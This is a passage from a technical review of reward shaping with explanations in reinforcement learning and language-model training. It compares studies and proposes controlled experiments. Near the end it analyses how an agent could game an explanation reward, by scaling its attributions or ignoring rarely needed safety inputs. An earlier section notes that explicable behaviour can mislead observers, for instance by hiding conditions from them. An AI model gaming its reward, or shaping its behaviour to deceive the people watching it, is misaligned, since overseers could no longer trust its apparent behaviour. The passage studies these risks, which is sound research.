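These results are good evidence that the agents learned the task. But the agents were compared only with hand-designed or random rules, not with the same agent trained without the explanation reward. The explanation reward may have prevented some failures, caused some or made no difference. Testing this would mean removing the explanation term from the reward and training again, which would take less computing time than the original experiment because SHAP would not have to run.

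Adeogun applied SHAP to the trained agents and found that interference and the time left before a machine stops had the largest average attributions. Engineers would expect both to matter, but ordinary agents might rely on the same two inputs, so this doesn't show that the reward made the attributions more concentrated. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to choose between conflicting settings. The text gives a speed of 2 metres per second and a transmission power of 0 dBm (one milliwatt), while the parameter table gives 5 metres per second and a maximum of one watt.

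*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) trains an agent to defend a company's network against multi-stage attacks, and feeds explanation signals into the training. Compared with their earlier system, the success rate rose from 84.7 to 89.6 per cent, and the F1-score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.887 to 0.915. Phan and Bauschert also report better fidelity and more compact explanations, so explainability and performance improved together. But the study is similarly limited as evidence for the reward itself, because the new system includes several kinds of explanation and its overall scores don't show how much the training signals contributed.

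### A trading agent that must not contradict the news

Wendimu (2025), in *Optimizing Explainable Deep Q-Learning via SHAP, LIME, & Policy Visualization*, a master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, reports a case where performance fell. Wendimu trained deep Q-networks to trade Apple shares. The agent sees its cash, its shares, the day's opening, highest and lowest prices, and a sentiment score that measures how positive the news is. It can buy, sell or hold. Its reward is

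(net worth − initial balance) − βm,

where m is 1 if the agent buys when the sentiment score is below −0.2 or sells when it is above 0.2. Otherwise m is 0. The penalty β is 1,000. The ordinary agent has the same network but no penalty.

This reward depends only on whether a trade agrees with the news. Its calculation doesn't use an explanation, although Wendimu describes it as a reward for explainability. Wendimu applied SHAP after training, along with LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the agent's outputs for similar inputs. The penalty does make one part of the agent's behaviour easy to describe, since the agent should rarely buy on bad news, but the rest of its policy can be as complicated as before.

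| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final net worth | $10,444 | $10,982 |
| Total return | 4.44% | 9.82% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Purchases | 6 | 9 |
| Sales | 5 | 3 |
| Steps without a trade | 2,188 | 2,187 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The agent with the penalty had a much higher Sharpe ratio. Its return was less than half the other agent's, so if the risk-free return is zero, its returns must have varied about 14 times less. Better decisions could have this effect, but so could keeping more money in cash, which doesn't fluctuate.

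The agents made 11 and 12 trades in 2,199 steps. With so few trades, one well-timed purchase could change which agent looks better. If each step is one trading day, the test covers almost nine years and the returns are about 0.5 and 1.1 per cent a year, so neither agent traded successfully.

The returns reported in the thesis are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a return of 154.32 per cent for the agent with the penalty, and the conclusion compares this with 67.09 per cent for the ordinary agent. The Sharpe ratios are the same as in the table. The penalty halved the return according to the table but more than doubled it according to the conclusion. The table is more credible because its returns match the final net worths, but the inconsistency makes the thesis weak evidence on whether the penalty hurt performance.

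Wendimu also tested the agents on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. The methods chapter describes no explanation term in the reward for this task, and Wendimu lists its absence as a limitation. The "explainable" agent averaged 192.4 over its last 50 episodes, compared with 145.3 for the ordinary agent, and Wendimu credits the improvement to explainability. But running SHAP and LIME after training can't improve an agent's performance. If the methods chapter is correct, both agents had the same reward, and the 47-point gap came from chance or an undocumented difference between them.

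Other CartPole figures are also inconsistent. In one table, the agents converged after 55 and 130 episodes. In another, they converged after about 400 and 600, although training lasted only 200. Decision times are inconsistent too. In the trading task, the agent with the penalty took 2.7 times as long per decision as the ordinary one, but in a third task, Acrobot, the ordinary agent took more than four times as long as the penalized one. Since Wendimu gave the agents identical networks, the reward can't explain either difference.

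In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, and it loses 1 point of reward per step. For this task, the experimental chapter does describe an extra penalty, for applying force against the direction of movement. The agent with this penalty had an average reward of −84.1, and the ordinary agent had −96.2. Pushing in the direction of movement adds energy to the pendulum, so the penalty steers the agent toward useful actions. This could speed up learning whether or not it makes the agent easier to explain.

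### How an extra reward can help or hurt the task

A hint like the one in Acrobot is most useful when the task reward is rare, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal can't easily tell which of its earlier actions helped. An extra reward at each step gives it something to learn from sooner. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It uses SHAP or LIME to estimate how much each token contributed to an answer's score, then turns those estimates into token rewards. Because the estimates are noisy, the method searches for a suitable way to weight them by training models with different weightings and comparing the results.

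The base-station agents need such help less because they already receive a task reward after every allocation. Their explanation reward also reflects a batch of past decisions, so the agents can't use it to identify which allocation was good.

Another possible benefit is regularisation, which discourages a model from becoming more complicated than its task requires. An agent with many inputs may respond to patterns that occurred by chance during training, and relying on fewer inputs can prevent this. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that, in the video game Pong, only policies with at least a minimum level of interpretability solved the game. A benefit from regularisation is more plausible for Adeogun's agents, which have 13 inputs, than for the base-station agents, which have only three, all relevant.

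Too much pressure to simplify removes information the agent needs. *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem for agents whose Q-values are weighted sums of their inputs, with a setting that removes more inputs as it is raised. If the setting is too high, the agent loses important inputs and its policy gets worse, but if it is too low, irrelevant inputs remain and the agent may learn from noise.

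Suppose a service needs 20 blocks when the signal is good and 40 when it is poor, for the same amount of traffic. An agent that uses only traffic must choose the same number in both cases. Choosing 20 leaves half of the traffic waiting when the signal is poor, while choosing 40 wastes 20 blocks that other services may need when the signal is good. An agent that uses both inputs avoids these losses, but its attributions are less concentrated.

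A bonus can affect learning even if it contains no information. Suppose an agent ignores future rewards and starts with a Q-value of zero for each of two actions, whose task rewards are −0.5 and 0.2. If it tries the worse action first, that action's Q-value falls below zero and the agent switches to the other. With a constant bonus of 0.91, the worse action brings 0.41, so its Q-value rises above zero and the agent keeps choosing it until random exploration leads it to try the better one. The better action is still the best choice, but the agent takes longer to find it. In other tasks, sticking with an action for longer might help. A difference between agents with and without a bonus can therefore come from the size of the bonus alone.

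### Is there a trade-off between explainability and performance?

*Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) cites another team's work in which policies that reveal which data they selected matched a baseline's predictive performance and produced explanations faster. Yet the same paper describes a "fundamental trade-off" between explainability and performance for any predictive model, and researchers often assume that a more explainable model must perform worse.

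The trade-off appears to depend on the task and the type of model. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures interpretability by a policy's size and running time. It found that the best combination of performance and interpretability came from a decision tree in Pong, but from a neural network in a game about landing a spacecraft. Qing and colleagues conclude that methods that build human knowledge into training can achieve both high explainability and high performance. They also note that the field has no standard criteria for explainability, so studies may disagree about the trade-off simply because they measure different things.

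An explanation reward can't raise the highest task return that any policy can achieve. So if an agent trained on the composite reward earns more task reward than an ordinary agent, the ordinary agent hasn't found the best policy. The explanation reward may have helped the other agent to learn, but the result wouldn't mean that explainable decisions are better in themselves. With longer training or better settings, the ordinary agent could catch up.

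The base-station results allow another interpretation. The task reward there only approximates delay, so an agent could achieve lower delay but earn less task reward by reserving more capacity than that reward favours. Rezazadeh and colleagues would have to report the task reward separately for both agents to show which interpretation is right.

The stage of training matters too, because an explanation reward might help early on, when the agent knows little, but reduce performance later, when an agent trained without it has learned to use inputs that the reward discourages. A researcher who stops training early would then report a benefit that longer training would have reversed.

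### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The missing experiment would compare several versions of the same agent, which differ only in their extra reward or training time.

| Extra reward | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| None | How well the ordinary agent does |
| None, but with 2.7 times as many episodes | Whether more training would work as well for the same computing time |
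| A constant equal to the average explanation reward | The effect of a bonus of that size |
| Explanation rewards saved from another run, in random order | The effect of a bonus with the same size and variation |
| The real explanation reward | The effect of the explanations themselves |

The most important control is the version that receives the same rewards in random order, so that they are unrelated to its decisions. If it does as well as the real version, the explanations didn't cause the improvement. This is a real possibility in the base-station study, where the published reward has little connection to individual actions. Random rewards have also helped elsewhere, such as in Prabhudesai and colleagues' training of language models.

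*RICE* (2024), which presents a method for using explanations to improve agents after their initial training, included a similar control. One set of tests used the same training method with different explanations, including random ones. The agents improved significantly more with real explanations. None of the studies of the SHAP-based and entropy-based rewards has made such a comparison.

Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's starting parameters and its exploration. Suppose the median delay varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. With one run per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 milliseconds, so the 1.6-millisecond difference in the first base-station study could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per version, the standard error falls to 0.45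 milliseconds, and the same difference would be convincing. Using the same traffic for each version would make the comparison more precise.

The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several values of μ, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Results for a single value can't show whether the reward generally helps or whether that value happened to suit the simulator. This is especially important because SHAP values can differ in size between studies. After 500 episodes, traffic had a SHAP value of 3.5 in the decision plotted in Rezazadeh and colleagues' first study, and 10.34 in the corresponding plot in *SliceOps*. If the other two attributions were zero, these decisions would have explanation rewards of 3.9 and about 1,360. The least concentrated record in each batch would usually keep the reward well below the higher figure, but the same μ could still have very different effects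 in the two studies.

To find out whether explainability reduced performance, the researchers must measure both. Attribution entropy alone is not a sufficient measure of explainability, because the agent is trained to reduce it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test of fidelity, in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see how much the agent's performance falls. A larger fall suggests a more accurate explanation. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanation methods, includes measures of this kind and also measures stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

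Such tests are mainly used to compare explanations of the same agent, and they can mislead when used to compare different agents. Suppose one agent relies entirely on traffic, another relies equally on three inputs, and SHAP describes both correctly. Removing the top input disables the first agent but leaves the second with two of its three inputs. The first agent gets a higher fidelity score, although its explanation is no more accurate. A fairer test would remove each input in turn and check how well the attributions predict the changes in the agent's output.

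Finally, the experiments lack a test with people. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring whether explanations help network operators finish tasks faster and find more errors, and whether operators trust the system. *ReShap* (2026) shows that such tests are feasible. It uses SHAP to build interpretable policies from trained game-playing agents, compares their performance with that of the original agents, and asks people to judge how clear and trustworthy the policies are. But it builds these policies after training, so it doesn't test an explanation reward.

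Wendimu describes an earlier experiment by Prashan Madumal and colleagues that measured understanding more directly. They showed 120 people the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents and asked them to predict what the agents would do. People who received causal explanations scored an average of 10.9 out of 16, compared with 8.5 for people who received none. Their trust also tended to be higher, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

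An equivalent test for the base station would show network engineers the decisions of agents trained with and without the explanation reward. All the engineers would see the same kind of SHAP chart and then predict the agent's allocation in new situations. The score would have to account for how varied the allocations are, because an agent that always allocates 20 blocks is easy to predict even if nobody understands why it does.

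## How else can explanations guide an agent's training?

Explanations can guide training without rewarding an agent for concentrated attributions. The SHAP-and-entropy method explains the agent's own decisions and uses those explanations in the reward. Other methods explain the agent's forecasts, the program that scores its work or the purpose of its moves, and one of them doesn't change the reward. What a method explains and whether it changes the reward affect whether the agent can gain by changing its explanation, and whether the best policy for the task is still the best one under that method.

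### Weighting inputs by their attributions

Li and colleagues use SHAP values to help an agent judge which situations are alike. Their method, RSA2C, has an actor and a critic, as PPO does, but neither is a neural network. The actor stores a limited number of representative states, each with its own coefficient. In a new state, it adds up the coefficients, multiplying each by the similarity between the stored state and the new one, and the total is its average action. The similarity is

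exp[−½(w₁d₁² + … + wₙdₙ²)],

where dᵢ is the difference between the two states in feature i, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature.

In each round of training, the program computes SHAP values for the critic's forecast of the return and converts them into the feature weights, with a small positive minimum. Suppose two states differ by 1 in a single feature. If the feature's weight is 2, their similarity is 0.37, and the actor can learn to act differently in them. If the weight is 0.02, the similarity is 0.99, and whatever the actor learns in one state carries over almost entirely to the other, so the agent doesn't have to relearn the same behavior for every value of an unimportant feature.

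The task reward stays the same, so the agent gets no extra reward for concentrated attributions. Li and colleagues also guard against a feedback loop between attributions and forecasts. The critic that produces the SHAP values doesn't use the weights derived from them, and it learns faster than the actor, so the attributions stay fairly stable while the policy changes.

Because the critic's forecast is a sum of similarities, the program can calculate the averages over missing features directly instead of sampling thousands of subsets. One version, RSA2C-KME, fills in missing features without regard to the ones present, while another, RSA2C-CME, accounts for how the features depend on each other. On a walking task, RSA2C-KME needed about 10 per cent more arithmetic per round than the same method without SHAP. RSA2C-CME needed about four times as much, although its rounds took only 7 per cent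 longer than RSA2C-KME's.

A weakness of the method is that the attributions explain the forecast, while the weights affect the choice of action. The features that matter for each can differ a lot in Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright. The agent observes the cosine and sine of the rod's angle and its speed of rotation. The forecast should be the same for a rod at rest to the left of upright as for one at rest equally far to the right, but the two need opposite pushes. The sine distinguishes these positions but may contribute little to the forecast. RSA2C-KME ranked the sine last early in training, although Li and colleagues note that it mainly determines the direction of the swing. By the end, it ranked second. RSA2C-CME emphasised the sine from the start, so the way the program fills in missing features influenced which features the agent treated as important.

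Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return. Part of the gap comes from the method's limited ability to represent the right answer, and longer training doesn't remove it. Noise in the observed states widens the gap, but this effect disappears as the noise goes to zero. The rest shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^¼, where T is the number of updates, so halving it takes about 16 times as many updates. The proof assumes, among other things, that the stored states are far enough apart and that the agent's experience soon stops depending on its starting point. It doesn't compare SHAP weights with equal weights, so only experiments can show whether the SHAP weights help.

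### Where the weights helped, and where soft actor-critic won

Li and colleagues trained each method ten times on Pendulum, a two-legged walker, and Ant, a four-legged robot with 105 features and eight joints. The table shows average returns, with returns under noisy observations (noise variance 0.01) in brackets. Higher returns are better, and Pendulum returns are always negative.

| Method | Pendulum | Walker | Ant |
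|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C-KME | −140 (−153) | 279 (273) | 962 (955) |
| RSA2C-CME | −142 (−155) | 276 (269) | 971 (951) |
| Same method, equal weights | −693 (−762) | 265 (264) | 957 (923) |
| Same method, no SHAP | −719 (−785) | 264 (253) | 954 (934) |
| Soft actor-critic | −161 (−155) | 314 (252) | 3,764 (3,248) |
| PPO | −205 (−272) | 202 (122) | 677 (−36) |

The version with equal weights is the kind of control that the base-station studies lack. In Pendulum it did far worse than RSA2C, so the learned weights made a large difference. But some of that difference may come from the inputs' different scales. The rod's speed ranges from −8 to 8, while the sine and cosine range from −1 to 1. With equal weights, a difference of 4 in speed adds 16 to the sum in the similarity formula, while the largest possible difference in cosine adds 4. Rescaling the inputs, a routine step in machine learning,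 might have recovered part of the gain without SHAP.

The benefit was small for the walker and nearly disappeared in Ant, where an older kernel method without SHAP weights scored 965. Soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks, scored almost four times as much in Ant. Its results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 972 compared with 7 for RSA2C-KME, but even a run one standard deviation below its average would have scored about 2,800, nearly three times as much as RSA2C. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of kernel methods in tasks with many features.

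Noise changed the ranking only for the walker, where soft actor-critic was ahead at a variance of 0.001 but behind at 0.005. RSA2C's tolerance for noise was also limited. At a variance of 0.5, its return fell to about −810 in Pendulum and below −460 in Ant. The high-noise tests included only the two versions of RSA2C, so they don't show whether other methods would have done better.

RSA2C-KME took 610 seconds to level off in Pendulum, compared with 213 for soft actor-critic. It was much faster for the walker (1,265 seconds against 13,143) and in Ant (508 against 10,288), even though it ran on a CPU and soft actor-critic used a GPU. But the Ant comparison is misleading, because RSA2C levelled off at a quarter of soft actor-critic's return. Comparing the time each method took to reach the same return would be fairer.

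The attributions give engineers a record of which features mattered at each stage of training. Li and colleagues compared this record with the physics of the tasks but didn't test whether it helped people understand the agent or predict its behavior. The policy can store up to 384 states in Pendulum and 4,096 in Ant, too many for a person to read.

### Dividing one score among many words

Shapley values can also help when a reward arrives late. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers gives each complete answer a single score. Every token is an action, so a 200-token answer gets one score for 200 actions, with little indication of which ones contributed to it.

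Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat the parts of an answer as the players in Shapley's calculation. A part can be a token, a phrase or a sentence. The payoff of a subset is the score that the reward model gives to the answer when blanks replace all the other parts. The language model receives each part's Shapley value as a reward when it finishes writing that part. The reward at step t is

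R_t(α) = R_t^KL + αR_t^Shap + (1 − α)R_t^final.

R_t^KL is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. R_t^Shap is the Shapley value of the part that ends at step t, or zero if no part ends there. R_t^final is the full score r at the last step and zero before it. When α is 0, the model receives the whole score at the last step, as in ordinary training, and when α is 1, the Shapley values replace that score.

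*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, by Ryan Koo and colleagues, contains a small example that shows how the division works. A reward model gives "I like apples" a score of 2.1, and gives these scores to the answer with words missing:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
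| like, apples | 1.7 |

Adding the words in the order they appear gives contributions of 0.3, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. The intermediate scores cancel, so the contributions add up to the final score minus the score of the blank answer. The same is true of every other order, and so of the Shapley values, which are the averages over all six orders. The Shapley values are 0.317 for "I", 0.617 for "like" and 1.167 for "apples". They add up to 2.1 because Cao and colleagues give the blank answer a score of zero.

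With α = 0.8, the language model would receive 0.253 for "I", 0.493 for "like" and 1.353 for "apples". The last reward is 0.933 for the word plus 0.42, the remaining fifth of the score. The three rewards still add up to 2.1.

A 20-token answer has more than a million subsets of tokens, so for longer answers Cao and colleagues use phrases or sentences as the players. They also replace Shapley values with Owen values, which put related parts in groups. While the program examines one group, it includes or leaves out each of the other groups as a whole. The number of scores it needs then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of doubling with each added part.

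Owen values generally differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues, who also use them, state that the two are equal. If "like" and "apples" form a group in the example, "I" can be added only before or after both of them, so its Owen value is the average of 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.35 instead of 0.317. The other two words get 0.60 and 1.15. The total is still 2.1, so the approximation changes only how the credit is divided among the words.

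The method also depends on how the reward model scores answers with gaps. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring unfinished answers, because reward models are trained on complete ones. Zhang, who co-wrote *SCAR*, says that SCAR avoids this problem by dividing up the score of a complete answer. But SCAR still needs the reward model to score answers full of blanks, which are just as unlike the training data. Cao and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and add that the method may not suit rule-based rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematics.

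### Why the best policy stays the same

Both papers state that dividing the score doesn't change which policy is best. For *SCAR*, this is because every complete answer earns the same total as before, since αr + (1 − α)r = r, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is also the same. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return.

This argument requires a discount factor of 1, the usual setting for text. With a factor of 0.9 and α = 1, the three words would be worth 0.317 + 0.9 × 0.617 + 0.81 × 1.167 = 1.82 at the start of the answer, while a single final score would be worth 0.81 × 2.1 = 1.70. A language model would then gain by putting the highest-credit words first.

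The argument also holds for any other way of dividing the score, including equal or random shares. It therefore shows that the method doesn't change the best policy, but not that Shapley values are a good choice. It also applies only to perfect training. When training stops early, two rewards with the same best policy can lead to different results, so a better division might still help.

Koo and colleagues use potential-based shaping to argue for the same conclusion. They define the potential of an unfinished answer as the sum of the attributions of its words so far, but those attributions depend on how the answer ends. "I like" has a potential of 0.933 if "apples" follows, and its potential may differ if another word follows. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it requires a potential that depends only on the current state. Comparing the totals of complete answers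 avoids this problem.

Their reward differs from that of *SCAR* in another way. It is

r′ = w₁Er + w₂r,

where E is a token's share of the attributions after softmax, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the program pays the second part only once, at the end, each answer's total is again r. But softmax makes every share positive. Suppose two words have attributions of −1 and 3, and the answer's score is 2. The harmful word gets a share of 0.018 and earns a small reward of 0.036 instead of losing 1. Softmax also spreads credit thinly over long answers. If one token among 200 has an attribution of 1 and the rest have none, that token gets only 1.3 per cent of the score.

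*SCAR* keeps negative values. In an example from the paper, a model continues a film review by calling some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and the story "powerful and moving". "Moving" receives 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while parts of the phrase about disturbing scenes lose reward. An earlier method divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights and gives much of the credit to the full stop.

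### What the language-model experiments found

Cao and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, summarise Reddit posts and give helpful answers. They trained each model five times. The table shows the average score from the reward model on test prompts.

| Task | Model | Single final score | Equal shares | *SCAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
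| Summaries | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The column for equal shares separates the effect of more frequent rewards from the effect of the attributions. Rewarding every token equally helped a little in two tasks and hurt performance in the third, so most of the gain came from how *SCAR* divided the score.

A high score from a reward model doesn't guarantee a good answer. The reward model for summaries matched people's preferences only about 74 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues therefore had other language models compare 1,000 outputs per task. These models preferred the *SCAR* summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2 per cent of comparisons, and the *SCAR* answers in 56.3 per cent. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so both results are clearly above 50 per cent. The advantage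 is still smaller than the reward scores for summaries suggest.

*SCAR* takes more computation per step. In summarization, the version that credits single tokens earned less reward per hour of computing than the attention-based method. The version that credits phrases earned more than the alternatives in the same time, but this comparison is based on only one training run per method.

The results of Koo and colleagues are less consistent. They first set the weights by hand, giving the attributions a weight of 0.8. They then ran 25 trials of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next weights to try. Each trial used 80 training examples. They also tried combining SHAP with LIME and with attention weights. The table gives test scores for two sets of prompts, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to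 the starting model's.

| Division of the score | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF wins | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single final score) | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| SHAP, weights set by hand | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| SHAP, optimised weights | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

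SHAP alone raised the win rate on one set of prompts and lowered it on the other. SHAP and LIME together did best on every measure in the table, although LIME alone, with optimised weights, won slightly more often on HH-RLHF (57.6 per cent). Adding attention weights to the pair made every result worse. A successful search would have avoided this by giving the attention weights no influence, so 25 trials were probably too few, as Koo and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared many combinations, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

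Both papers used a seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and the same reward model for helpful answers, but ordinary training scored 6.93 in one and 5.94 in the other. This difference is larger than the improvement either paper reports over ordinary training on this task, so their scores don't show which way of dividing the reward is better.

These methods explain the reward model rather than the language model that learns from it. They may show a developer which phrases get high scores from the reward model, including those that get them for bad reasons. They don't show why the language model produced a phrase, and they don't reward it for being easier to explain.

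### Explaining moves with concepts

Even an accurate list of attributions can be hard for players or drivers to use. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) instead use the same sentences to train an agent and to teach people. Each sentence names one or more concepts, which must come from human knowledge of the task, relate to its goal and apply in many situations, so "This move has a higher Q-value" doesn't qualify. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, the concepts include blocking an opponent's win and controlling the centre.

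A neural network matches moves to sentences. It converts the game states before and after a move into a list of numbers, and does the same for each sentence. If D is the distance between the two lists, training minimises

(D − y)²,

where y is 0 for a correct pair and 1 for a wrong one. To explain a move, the program picks the closest sentence. If the sentence names a concept, the agent also receives an extra reward. The explanation decides when to pay, but the designers still have to decide how much, and for Connect 4 they did so by trying different values.

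Das and colleagues used these rewards to train MuZero, an algorithm that learns to plan ahead in games. In Connect 4, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without the extra rewards to reach a similar win rate. The program chose the wrong explanation 13.9 per cent of the time, but the agent learned about as fast as one whose rewards came directly from expert-written rules. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the program almost always chose the right explanation. The agent performed only as well as one with the game's standard reward.

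The saving in Connect 4 doesn't account for the data and labelling that the explanations required. Das and colleagues trained the matching network on about three million examples, taking the correct pairs from an expert agent's play and labelling them with hand-written rules. Designers who have such rules can use them to reward the agent directly, without a matching network. The network could be more useful in tasks with concepts that people can recognise but nobody can write rules for, but the study didn't test such tasks.

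Rewarding an agent for concepts can change which policy is best. If the reward for making three in a row is large enough, an agent may get more reward by building more rows before it wins. Das and colleagues measured the win rate as well as the reward, so they would have noticed if this had seriously harmed the agent's play.

They also tested the explanations on 75 people playing Connect 4 and 105 playing Lunar Lander. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with one kind of explanation or none, and then played three more. In Connect 4, people who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's next move, or the estimated values of the possible moves. The program's explanations helped about as much as explanations written from the correct labels.

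A correct explanation can still contain too much for people to use. In Lunar Lander, full concept explanations didn't help. The agent fires its engines many times a second, and the same concepts apply at almost every step. People improved significantly more only when the program both removed the less urgent concepts and grouped repeated moves into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

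The study scored participants with the reward functions used to train the agents, which include points for the concepts, so someone who learned from the explanations to play in the centre could score higher without winning more games. The study is still stronger evidence of a benefit to people than any of the experiments with SHAP-based rewards, none of which tested explanations on users.

However, the sentences describe what a move achieves rather than what caused the agent to choose it. The matching network's only input is the game, so if the agent blocked an opponent's row by accident while pursuing another plan, the explanation would still be that it played there to block. Such explanations can teach people to play better without accurately describing the agent.

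### Behaving as people expect

An agent may need fewer explanations if it behaves as observers expect. Research on such behaviour, called explicable behaviour, began with planning programs. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a planner that learned from people's feedback which plans they would find natural. In user studies with a simulated car and a delivery robot, participants rated its plans as more explicable than the optimal ones.

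Gong and Zhang (2022) extended the idea to reinforcement learning in *Explicable Policy Search*. In one example, a drone flies in a strong wind that its observer doesn't know about. The observer expects it to fly almost straight to its destination. A wide curve would be the most efficient route, but a zigzag close to the straight line would look less strange. The agent has to weigh efficiency against the observer's expectations.

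It does so by maximising

(expected task return) − λD_KL(p_A ‖ p_H).

Here p_A is the probability distribution over the agent's possible courses of action and their results, and p_H is the distribution the observer expects. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ has the same role as μ in a composite reward.

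Suppose the agent chooses once between two routes. The left route earns 9 and the right one 10, but the observer expects the agent to go left with a probability of 0.8. For a single choice with a certain outcome, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to

p_H(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

With λ = 1, the agent goes left about 60 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it goes right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. As λ grows, the agent's choices approach the 80 per cent left and 20 per cent right that the observer expects. It doesn't always go left, because the observer expects it to go right some of the time.

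The agent can't observe people's expectations directly, and they depend on two unknowns, what the observer thinks the agent wants and how the observer thinks the world works. Gong and Zhang show that the agent doesn't have to learn these separately. It is enough to show people pairs of trajectories, ask which one they expected more, and learn a single function u from their answers. The reward for each step then becomes

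r + λ(u + H_next + H_policy),

where H_policy is the policy entropy and H_next is the entropy of the next state. The entropy terms follow from the divergence, which penalises an agent for being more predictable than the observer expects. A reward for explicable behaviour can thus include a bonus for high policy entropy, as soft actor-critic does.

Gong and Zhang tested the method on navigation tasks in a 7 × 7 area, with random errors in the agent's moves and simulated observers who misunderstood the environment in various ways. They also ran a user study with simulated driving, in situations where people tend to misjudge how a car will respond. They report that the method produced safe driving that participants preferred to that of the alternatives.

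This score depends only on what the agent does, so the agent can't raise it by changing its network without changing its behaviour. The agent could still exploit errors in u, which comes from a limited number of human judgements. The method also doesn't reveal how the agent makes decisions. An agent with thousands of inputs and a very complicated policy can behave exactly as people expect.

Meeting people's expectations can be harmful when those expectations are wrong. A driver who doesn't notice ice may expect the car to keep its speed. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) addresses this by training the agent to behave explicably while minimising safety risks. The agent's behaviour can also mislead people without being dangerous. The drone's zigzag makes the flight look more normal, which could keep the observer from noticing the wind. The 2016 paper on planning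 described conforming to wrong expectations as an extreme case of deception.

### How the approaches compare

The table includes the SHAP-and-entropy reward for comparison. "Best policy" means the best policy for the original task reward.

| Approach | Object of the explanation | Place in training | Can the best policy change? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-and-entropy reward | The agent's decisions | Extra reward | Yes | Lower delay in two base-station simulations, without controls for chance |
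| RSA2C (Li and colleagues) | The critic's forecast | Weights on the actor's inputs | No, but the weights affect which policies the agent finds | Large gain over equal weights in one of three tasks; far behind soft actor-critic in Ant |
| Dividing a final score (Cao and colleagues; Koo and colleagues) | The reward model's score | Timing of the reward | No, if the shares add up to the score and there is no discounting | Gains in three text tasks with *SCAR*; mixed results with SHAP alone |
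| *State2Explanation* (Das and colleagues) | The purpose of a move | Extra reward | Yes | Faster learning in Connect 4; user studies with 180 people in total |
| Explicable policy search (Gong and Zhang) | None; people judge the behaviour itself | Extra reward | Yes, by design | Navigation simulations and a user study on driving |

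## Can an agent earn the explanation reward without becoming easier to understand?

The formula for the explanation reward allows an agent to earn more without becoming easier to understand. The agent can make all its attributions larger in the same proportions, or ignore an input that rarely matters but is sometimes needed to prevent accidents. No study of SHAP-and-entropy rewards reports an agent doing either, but none checked for it.

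### Larger attributions earn more

In the earlier worked example, SHAP values of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2 give an entropy of 0.46 and a reward of 2.16. Doubling them to 6.0, 1.0 and 0.4 leaves their proportions unchanged, so the explanation is no simpler. Yet the entropy falls to 0.06 and the reward rises to about 15.6, because softmax depends on the differences between the values, which also double.

| SHAP values | Entropy with softmax | Explanation reward | Entropy after dividing by the sum |
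|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 1.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.46 | 2.16 | 0.60 |
| 6.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.06 | 15.6 | 0.60 |

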